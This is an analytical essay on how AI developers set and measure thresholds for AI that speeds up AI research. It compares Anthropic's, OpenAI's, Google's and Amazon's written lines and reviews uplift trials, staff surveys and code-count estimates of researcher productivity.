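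An evaluator can also overcount by multiplying figures that have different baselines but include the same speedup. In the same example, one study might report that AI makes progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and another that progress is twice as fast as in the baseline period. Multiplying these gives 5, which counts the recent doubling twice. The correct calculation is 1.25 × 2 = 2.5, where 1.25 is the speedup AI already provided in the baseline period.

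Computing power raises a harder question, because revenue from AI now pays for much of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue from AI buys more compute. That compute produces better models, which earn more revenue, so there is a feedback loop even if no AI system does any research. By his count, which leaves out Google's Gemini, the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that he covers.

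Anthropic's policy keeps this loop out of its threshold by separating research automation from growth in compute, headcount and general productivity. This makes sense for measuring the effect of automation, but it leaves a gap in the estimate of harm, because extra chips can also make a dangerous capability arrive a year early. The forecast for each direct threat therefore has to include the extra chips, but only once. If the 24-month forecast in the example came from a trend in computing power, it already includes the chips that AI revenue is expected to buy, and shortening it to account for them would count them twice.

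The problem may be small for the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

### Where should the extra harm go?

The Frontier Model Forum's brief on thresholds left open how a company should use different kinds of thresholds together. There are at least three workable ways to do so for a capability that speeds up other harms.

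The most accurate method is to count all the harm under the direct threat, using the accelerated dates. The virus row would show 3%, acceleration would have no percentage of its own, and the total would be right. Risk models for direct threats can already include this adjustment. For example, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks, which link events so that the probability of each depends on the events leading to it. An earlier arrival date would change some of the inputs, and therefore the final risk.

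This method needs a forecast of the speed-up, and forecasters disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. In the virus example, tripling the pace of the capability would raise the risk from 1% to about 3.7%. Weighting those two risks by the forecast odds gives about 1.5% using the experts' median and 1.2% using the superforecasters'. The disagreement makes little difference here, but only because the invented ceiling of 5% is so low. The method also misses any threat that isn't on the list.

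A company could instead keep a separate row that contains only the multiplier. Writing it as "2×" rather than as a percentage would keep anyone from adding it to the other rows by mistake. The row would be more useful if it also showed the pace of defence and safety work, since the gap between capabilities and safety depends on both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track this gap. The easiest ways are to test models on both safety and capabilities research and to survey staff in both areas about how much AI helps them. Controlled trials would give better evidence but take much more effort. However, a multiplier on its own has no natural pass mark, because whether 2× is tolerable depends on the threats it multiplies.

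The remaining option is to treat the accelerating threshold as a trigger for reassessing the other threats. Crossing it would mean that the dates behind every other estimate needed revising, without implying any particular amount of harm. Anthropic's policy already works partly like this. At its threshold for automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither malicious employees nor users, even those backed by powerful states, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Nearly all of that concerns direct threats. IFP would also use thresholds to move resources from the riskiest automated research to safety, defences and wider use of existing AI. In the example, that could supply the 1.67-fold speed-up that brings the risk back down to 1%.

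A trigger is useful only if the reassessment comes soon enough. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that pose significantly greater risks. If the pace of AI development doubles, six months brings as much progress as a year used to.

These options work best together. The harm belongs under the direct threats, with earlier dates, and the multiplier belongs in its own row without a percentage. The company then uses the threshold to decide when to redo the estimates. Harms that no other row covers, such as a lasting shift in the balance of power between countries, need their own entry. In its February report, Anthropic was most concerned about such shifts and thought the value at stake could be a multiple of that in its other threat models, but its staff had not agreed on how likely these shifts were.

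### Does acceleration need its own threshold?

If the harm from acceleration is counted under the direct threats, a company could drop the separate threshold and watch only those threats. One argument against this is that a test for weapons help detects a dangerous model once it exists, while a test for acceleration can give warning that several such models will come sooner than planned, including models with dangers nobody has written a test for.

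Another reason is that AI can speed up research inside a company without any public release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that rules tied to public deployment miss this internal use. It also cites a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk.

Some of the researchers in that survey still doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the worry behind it. For example, a company can measure the share of code that AI writes quite precisely, but that share could reach 100% without bringing anyone closer to building a weapon.

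Vague thresholds can be hard to test. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a critique of OpenAI's framework, calls its self-improvement threshold "hardly falsifiable", partly because a fivefold acceleration lasting several months might fall within the error of existing measurements. It adds that self-improvement was the only closely watched category without any outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card, while biology and hacking each had at least two.

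These objections are strongest against a threshold meant to measure harm. A threshold that only triggers a reassessment can be cruder, since a false alarm takes up some analysts' time and perhaps causes a delay. A false alarm does more harm if crossing the threshold also halts research. In the example where defence keeps pace, a halt would preserve a 1% risk that faster progress would have cut to 0.5%.

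## What lines have AI developers written down?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a written threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's main number is a doubling of the pace of progress, and OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up. All three companies also have a version based on what AI systems can do, whether or not progress has sped up yet. A small change in wording can multiply the speed-up a model needs to reach the threshold.

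### Anthropic: replace the researchers or double the pace

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met in either of two ways.

The replacement route is met if Anthropic's models could do the jobs of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic gives no reason for the factor of five, but some allowance makes sense because AI keeps getting cheaper. If running costs fell 2.8-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for training compute, a system that cost five times as much as the staff would cost the same as them within about 19 months. The rest of the test is strict, since models that did 95% of the work and left a few people to choose what to study would not meet it.

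The pace route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities overall are improving at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research rather than extra staff, chips or general productivity, so that the trend would probably accelerate progress even more if it continued. This burden of proof is fairly light, since a forecast of the doubling and a plausible link to automation are enough.

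The pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic crosses its threshold only if progress is at least twice as fast as both the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much and the pace the company would have expected without AI. To use invented numbers, suppose the earlier record was 1. Ideas have since become harder to find, so the pace would now be 0.6 without AI, but with AI it is 1.5. AI has made progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but Anthropic has not crossed the threshold because 1.5 is less than double the record. Now suppose instead that a boom in chips would have raised the pace to 1.3 without AI, and that with AI it is 2.2. That is more than double the record but only 1.7 times the expected pace without AI, so Anthropic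 still has not crossed the threshold.

A company could cross the threshold by either route first. At the low end of Forethought's estimates, complete automation makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, which would meet the replacement test but not the pace test. Conversely, AI could double the pace while people still made the important decisions.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. The closest threshold it had was for autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic demoted the replication threshold to a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the new threshold into two levels.

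AI would reach Anthropic's lower level by fully automating entry-level research work at the company. The higher level required a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute, to about a thousandfold in a year. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute had grown a little over 30-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024, and it squared that figure to get the threshold, which therefore fits two years of average growth into one.

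The current policy still sets its threshold at double the normal pace of progress, but does not commit to a figure for the baseline. Its worked example uses 9-fold growth a year, which becomes 81-fold a year at double the pace. If 9-fold were the true baseline, the old thousandfold standard would require progress more than three times as fast as normal, rather than twice as fast.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the lower level was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

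The February rewrite described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers were unsure whether this meant the pace of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. The two readings differ widely. Under the simplest assumptions, that software accounts for half of progress and that labour and compute count equally in research, doubling the pace requires researchers to be nine times as productive. In April Anthropic confirmed that it meant the pace of capabilities, and described the edit as mostly a clarification, with some substantive changes to fit what it had intended.

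In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that steady or slowing AI progress does not meet the threshold, even if the company estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. It argued that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate, and the threshold is meant to catch the onset of AI that dramatically improves itself. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

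That exclusion suits a threshold for runaway acceleration, but it leaves out some of the harm that AI research tools can cause. Suppose progress is slowing, so that a dangerous capability would take 36 months to arrive without AI's help, but AI keeps it on its old schedule of 24 months. AI has brought the danger forward by a year. But a government that had planned around the old trend would have as much time to prepare as it expected, so the practical harm is smaller than that of a sudden acceleration.

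In both April and July, Anthropic settled an ambiguity by choosing the reading that made the threshold harder to cross. There was a good argument for each choice, but Anthropic made both after its models had come close enough for the wording to matter, which invites the suspicion of hindsight that Koessler and colleagues warned about. A company can reduce that suspicion by settling such questions while its models are still far from the threshold.

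### OpenAI: a better-staffed laboratory, then a fivefold pace

OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds date from April 2025. Its framework had previously grouped self-improvement with other abilities under "model autonomy". OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category because it poses a distinct risk and requires different tests from abilities such as a model's capacity to survive and replicate.

A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what the same researchers could do in 2024. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, notes that the help is cumulative, so three models that each add a third of an assistant's worth of help would together be enough, even if none looked like a great advance on the one before.

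OpenAI treats High as an early milestone, a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and wants to have made significant progress on security and large-scale safety research by then. If the assistant contributes as much as the researcher, each researcher's effective work doubles. On the simplest assumptions, that makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, so a company could reach High before anyone noticed a change in pace.

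OpenAI's Critical level is for AI that can fully automate AI research. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist (the leading indicator), or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months (the lagging indicator). OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks, which implies that the step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

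Under the same simple assumptions, a fivefold overall pace requires software progress to be 9 times as fast (½ × 9 + ½ = 5), which requires researchers to work 9² = 81 times as fast. Anthropic's doubling requires them to work 9 times as fast. These figures are very sensitive to how much labour can do without more compute, but the gap between OpenAI's High and Critical levels for self-improvement is very large under any plausible assumptions, and OpenAI has no level between them.

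OpenAI still used this scheme in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on Critical tests for biology and hacking, but for self-improvement it has a section only on High tests. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated Astra at High and its companion model, Sol, below High.

OpenAI may soon replace this scheme. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a framework that better reflects what future models can do, but did not propose a new self-improvement threshold.

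*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, reported that OpenAI wanted developers to agree on a series of common thresholds but had left the exact levels open. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity would give companies a common scale for progress, but OpenAI would still have to choose the level at which to act.

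### Google and the other developers

Google's framework has an acceleration level, for AI that has substantially sped up AI development, and a separate automation level, for AI that can do the research by itself. In Google's 2025 wording, automation meant doing all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost. Anthropic would allow up to five times the cost. Separate levels let Google respond differently to a faster pace and to the loss of human researchers, while Anthropic has a single threshold that can be met in either of two ways.

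Google also sets alert thresholds on its tests, below its capability levels. Models improve between rounds of testing, so an alert set at the level itself could come too late. OpenAI's High level similarly gives early notice of Critical, but High is much further below Critical than Google's alert thresholds are below its levels.

Amazon's threshold requires full automation and sets no number for pace, so AI that tripled the speed of research with people still involved would not cross it. It ties automation to harm more closely than the other thresholds do, because the models that the automated research produces must be dangerous.

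Some developers have no separate threshold of this kind. Microsoft's 2025 framework put AI research under a broader heading, advanced autonomy. Meta's framework from the same year covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for automated research.

### The thresholds side by side

The table compares the current thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon with two that Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposed in March 2025.

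| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Number | Leading or lagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Research jobs that AI could do | Cost of the present staff | All of them, at up to 5× the cost | Leading |
| Anthropic, pace | Progress in overall AI capabilities | Expected and fastest sustained pace without much AI help | 2× | Lagging if observed, leading if expected |
| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | One mid-career engineer each | Leading |
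| OpenAI, Critical (ability) | Skill at research | Human scientists | Superhuman | Leading |
| OpenAI, Critical (pace) | Time per model generation | 2024 | One fifth, for several months | Lagging |
| Amazon | Making of severely risky frontier models | None | Full automation | Leading |
| Davidson, danger | Software progress that AI could cause | 2020–23 | 3× | Leading |
| Davidson, warning | Software progress achieved | 2020–23 | 2×, over three years' worth of progress | Lagging |

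OpenAI and Davidson use baselines with fixed dates. Anthropic's baseline is any period in which AI made no significant contribution to research. This definition cannot include AI help by mistake, but someone has to decide when that period ended. A fixed date avoids that decision but may include a period when AI had already begun to speed up research. That risk looks small for 2024, since the code output of Anthropic's engineers was still flat that year.

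Thresholds based on ability don't involve comparing multiples, but they also require difficult judgements. OpenAI would have to decide how to recognise a superhuman scientist, since a model might design experiments better than anyone and still be poor at choosing which problems are worth a year of work. Anthropic's replacement test is easier to picture because the company knows what its researchers do, but it would probably have to judge the result without removing them.

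### Why two, three or five?

Anthropic and OpenAI do not explain how they arrived at 2× and 5×. Davidson gives reasons for his danger line, which is AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If a company used to halve the compute needed for training every 12 months, an AI system that could shorten that period to 4 months would cross the line.

One reason is that such AI would have to be extremely capable. Davidson estimates that it would automate more than three quarters of research tasks, and that estimate may be low. If every piece of work needs every task in fixed proportion, AI would have to take over at least 89% of the work to allow the ninefold labour speed-up that a tripling requires. The share would be lower if researchers could work around the tasks that AI did badly.

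Davidson also considers a threefold pace, at which three halvings in a year would give an eightfold gain from better training algorithms alone. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without extra training compute, except that the starting model would already be close to dangerous. He adds that progress might get even faster soon after the speed-up reached 3×.

Davidson wanted companies to stop at his warning level of 2×, before they reached 3×, unless they had strong protections in place. A company reaches the warning level when it makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. If the training compute needed for a given capability used to halve every year, it would now fall eightfold in 18 months.

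He chose such a long period so that a lucky run would be less likely to set off the warning. If AI is very likely to be the cause, he would accept one year's worth of progress in six months. This is sensible because a company with good evidence about the cause has less need to wait for a clear trend.

The longer window has a serious weakness, however, because an average over a long period always trails a rising pace. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the pace of software progress starts at its old rate and then doubles every year. By the time the previous 18 months contained three years' worth of progress, the current pace would be about 3.2 times the old rate, already past the danger line. The six-month version would trigger at about 2.4 times the old rate. The 18-month warning therefore works only if the pace rises more gradually than in this example.

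Davidson recognised that the warning could fail if the acceleration were very sudden, so he proposed testing models on research tasks as well. The test only has to rule out a large and sudden jump. For example, a company might argue that a model that completes fewer than five of ten research tasks without help could not speed up progress dramatically, even if researchers found it quite useful. As models came close to passing, the company would replace the tasks with harder ones. Davidson described the whole proposal as rough, so its numbers are best read as approximate.

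Another way to choose a number would be to start from how long oversight takes. OpenAI worries that at the Critical level its oversight could not keep up. A model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take 10 weeks at double the pace, just under 7 at triple and 4 at five times. Anthropic gives outside reviewers of its risk reports 30 days to comment. At OpenAI's Critical pace of 4 weeks per generation, the next generation would be ready before such a review ended.

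By this reasoning, a month-long review stops being useful at roughly 5×, so a company that relied on such reviews would need to act at a lower multiple, and a company with slower reviews at a still lower one. The calculation leaves out the time governments and defenders need, which is probably much longer, but it does connect the number to a process that can fail.

### Is OpenAI's Critical level too late?

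In May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that the Critical level comes too late and that nobody can measure it. The critique argued instead for a limit on the length of task a model can complete, with an independent body doing the evaluation.

If "several months" means six, a company running at five times the old pace makes two and a half years' worth of progress before the lagging indicator is met. The critique rounds this up to three years. It also generously assumes that the pace jumps from 1× to 5× and stays there. If the pace took a year to climb steadily to 5×, the company would make another three years' worth of progress during the climb.

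The leading indicator might be met sooner, but the critique argues that this would still be too late, since a model would already have to be better at AI research than the best humans. The critique also objects to what it calls an escape hatch, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

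The best reply on timing is that OpenAI's High threshold comes much earlier than Critical and is intended to start the preparations that Critical would require. The company can also act before it is certain that a model has reached a threshold. In August, preliminary evidence that a model might have reached the Critical level for hacking led OpenAI to tighten its security and slow some of its training.

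This reply is only partly convincing. High can come when overall progress is barely 1.2 times as fast, while the lagging indicator for Critical requires progress to be 5 times as fast. A company past High would therefore cross no further threshold when the pace doubled or tripled, though Anthropic and Davidson would already be alarmed by then. The hacking case shows that OpenAI is willing to act early on a sudden, visible danger, but acceleration may build up over months without any single test result to prompt a decision.

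The critique is right that OpenAI leaves too much about measurement undefined. The framework does not specify what counts as a generation, how to tell when two improvements are equivalent, or how long "several months" is. These gaps matter more now than when OpenAI wrote the example, because a company that releases small updates every few weeks could call almost any of them a generation or a minor revision.

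A 5× threshold, however, is easier to measure against than a lower one. Epoch AI's 95% range for the time algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for training is 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold spread. Suppose a later measurement were just as uncertain and its errors were independent of the first. A measured fivefold speed-up could then be anything from about 2.2× to 11×, so some speed-up must have occurred, but a measured doubling could be anything from about 0.9× to 4.5×, which includes no speed-up at all. A measurement covering only a few months would probably be less certain. Adding a threshold at 2× or 3× would give OpenAI an earlier warning, but one that was harder to tell apart from ordinary variation in the pace of research.

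## Can uplift studies show that a line has been crossed?

OpenAI's High level depends on how much AI helps each researcher, and any estimate of a company's pace from its daily work starts from the same quantity. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial, which chooses at random which people or tasks get AI. On average, the people in the two groups should then be equally skilled, or the tasks equally difficult, so a difference in time or success that is too large to be chance must come from the AI.

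Such trials suit weapons help better than research speed, largely because they need people who are willing to work without AI.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting virology tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The study gave 77 participants the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Both groups worked with very little guidance. They received no laboratory training except in safety, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

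Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. It would have needed about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12% by the usual statistical standard.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a later analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Anthropic's pass mark for its own protocol trials, a factor of 2, falls inside that range, so a trial with 153 people and eight weeks of laboratory time could not have shown whether the models were above or below such a threshold.

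The AI group got further before failing. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Assembling DNA went worse, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

AI helped much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. An evaluator who tested only computer tasks would have been far more alarmed than one who tested only laboratory work.

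Although the laboratory trial was imprecise, it measured something close to the harm, since a novice has to produce a virus before releasing it. Its control group was also sound, because novices aren't used to doing virology with AI and few of them minded doing without it. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI tools. However, the models it tested are now more than a year old, so we can't use the result to conclude that newer models are below the threshold.

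### Developers with and without AI

The best-known trial on research speed is METR's from early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Each person therefore worked under both conditions, which keeps differences in skill from distorting the comparison.

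Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. In terms of speed, they thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when they were about 0.84 times as fast.

The slowdown result is out of date, since the main tools were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The participants also knew their own code unusually well, which probably left less for AI to add. The lasting finding is that skilled people could be wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, immediately after doing the work.

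### How the control group disappeared

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the range for the returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

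The bigger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One left out any issue that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

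A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to 18 hours each and the other four to 2 hours each. Across all ten, AI reduces the work from 200 hours to 116, a saving of 42%. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial finds a saving of only 10%.

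METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. That seems right for time saved, but some developers had moved towards tasks that AI does well, so the time they saved may overstate the value they gained. Some worked on other things while AI agents ran, and could not easily report how long each task had taken. Another developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

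METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable" but also reports that recent models speed developers up materially. These statements are consistent only because METR relied on conversations with participants as well as the timings. The conversations clearly indicated a speed-up, but the trial data were weak evidence of its size.

METR could address these problems in several ways, each with a drawback. It could pay more for short, intensive experiments, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding any but make the work less like their own. It could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. That would prevent some of the withholding, but it would deter even more of the people who depend most on AI and require more participants to detect the same effect.

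### Asking people how much AI helps

A survey needs no control group. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI, and distinguished speed from value, which earlier surveys had often conflated. *Speed* is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. *Value* is how much more useful work a person gets done. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed, but may have gained little value if the project didn't need a dashboard.

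In METR's survey, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed with AI. METR also asked about value in three differently worded questions, including how many copies of the respondent, without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2. Value is the better guide to a labour speed-up, but people who answer a vague question about productivity probably think of speed.

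Even the value figures may be too high. On one question, respondents put their gain in March 2025 at about 1.3 times, yet the 16 programmers in METR's first trial were slower with AI at around that time. They were different people doing different work, so this is only weak evidence. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may not be typical.

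Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. Fewer than 20 people answered each of the company's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The fourfold figure that Greenblatt doubted came from a Slack poll of 130 people for Claude Mythos Preview. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average was about twelvefold for the most capable internal model, but that staff had voted with emoji reactions in informal polls and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. METR had already objected in May that one of Anthropic's earlier surveys was too small and too loosely framed to reveal much about risk.

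Whether the poll's figure of 12 implies that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled depends on how one corrects it for exaggeration. On Greenblatt's preferred assumptions, progress doubles at a labour speed-up of 5.3. In METR's survey, the value medians were between about half and two thirds of the speed median. Scaling 12 down in the same way gives 5.6 to 8, which is above that threshold. Greenblatt cut the earlier figure of 4 to 1.55, and the same proportional cut turns 12 into about 4.7, which is below it. Neither correction was designed for this poll. Cotra's separate estimate of about 10 makes a large speed-up more believable but doesn't establish its size.

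To improve their surveys, METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, survey enough people, and prioritise managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. Redwood Research is sceptical of the fourfold figure but considers a careful survey one of the best available ways to estimate the labour speed-up.

Researchers can also ask what people would give up to keep their AI tools. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary for a month's access. This is weak evidence, partly because employers capture most of the value of their employees' work. METR would like to make the choice real by taking the tools away from some respondents for a month.

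Language models can also estimate how long work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) had one do this from records of people working with coding agents, and on average its estimates were within a factor of two or three of human estimates. Averaging over thousands of records would remove much of the random error, but not any bias the model and the humans share. If both overestimate the time needed without AI by 50%, the measured speed-up will be 50% larger than the real one.

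### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Code is easier to count than value. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa converts this into an overall gain for researchers with a short formula:

researcher uplift = code multiplier^(share of time once spent coding).

This is the Cobb-Douglas figure of about 2.8, based on researchers having once spent half their time coding. It assumes that AI helps only with code.

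Kwa's most useful result is that the uplift hardly depends on how readily coding can substitute for other research work, such as thinking about what to try. Economists use the same elasticity, σ, for labour and compute, where it matters more. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it once it becomes quick, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI has raised the productivity of each hour of coding by a factor of about 23 when σ is 0.5. When σ is 2, coding is a good substitute and researchers spend more time on it, so a factor of about 5 is enough to produce the same rise. The two effects almost cancel, and the uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases.

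The cancellation is a coincidence of the number 8. It works when code output has risen about 7.4-fold (the square of the constant *e*), and fails as output moves away from that. The same equations give very different answers for a fortyfold rise:

| How readily coding replaces other work (σ) | Uplift if code output rises 8× | Uplift if it rises 40× |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75× | 3.6× |
| 1 | 2.83× | 6.3× |
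| 2 | 2.91× | 11× |

Kwa had already calculated that output could exceed ten times the old level by the end of June if its growth continued. The count becomes a less useful measure of research as AI writes more of the code.

The uplift depends heavily on the share of time once spent coding, even for the eightfold rise. Kwa uses one half because most people he asked found it reasonable, but he is very unsure of it. A share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9, and 70% gives 4.3.

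The other weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may speed up routine code much more than the delicate code on which an expensive experiment depends. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. Among ten developers in METR's first trial, finished work contained somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many added lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to a 4.4-fold one, and the uplift to about 2.

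Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues have built tools to draw diagrams of a project's tasks and redone a whole statistical analysis for one quick check, neither of which they would have done by hand. People may also write more code than their research needs because writing it with AI is fun. As a made-up example, suppose that AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that half of what remains after trimming is useless. Useful output has then risen 2.7-fold, and the uplift is only 1.6.

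Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely, and his central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8. AI already wrote most of the code when that rise began, so more verbose code can't explain much of it. This is a good argument against verbosity as the explanation, but a weaker one against useless code, which could have grown along with total output. Kwa says others at METR disagree with him. An uplift of about 2.5 from coding help alone seems plausible for the spring of 2026, but a company's internal records of how its researchers spend their time would be better evidence than line counts.

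### How much of the research does AI lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a different kind of figure, the share of the work of building AI that is done by AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimates that Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. AI "leads" work when it mostly completes it from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator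 in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

This index comes closer than a line count to Anthropic's replacement test, which is whether AI could do all of the company's researchers' jobs. It covers far more than code, and its rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as grading noise. But Anthropic's model is grading its own contribution, and its grades may misstate how much people did in unrecorded conversations. Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures would help.

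The 26% share doesn't determine how much AI speeds up the work. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, and all the work had to happen in fixed proportions, output would be at most 1.35 times as high. If AI also made people several times faster at the work on which it only collaborates, the gain could be far larger.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include the median researcher's AI use, which was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October. Such heavy use suggests that researchers find the tools valuable, but OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, and cheap access encourages people to use AI for things that hardly matter. The outputs include lines of code, research experiments and a capabilities index. Of these outputs, the index is closest to what a pace threshold needs, and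 it doesn't depend on anyone guessing how long a task would have taken.

### Using biased measurements

An evaluator can still use a biased measurement if the direction of the bias is known. METR's second trial probably underestimated the time that AI saved. If the trial had found a speed-up above a threshold, the true speed-up would very likely have been above it too, but a low result would have been weak evidence that the true speed-up was below it. Self-reports mostly overstate the gain, so they are more useful for showing that a company is below a threshold. If staff who tend to exaggerate report a gain of only 1.3 times, their work has probably not doubled in speed.

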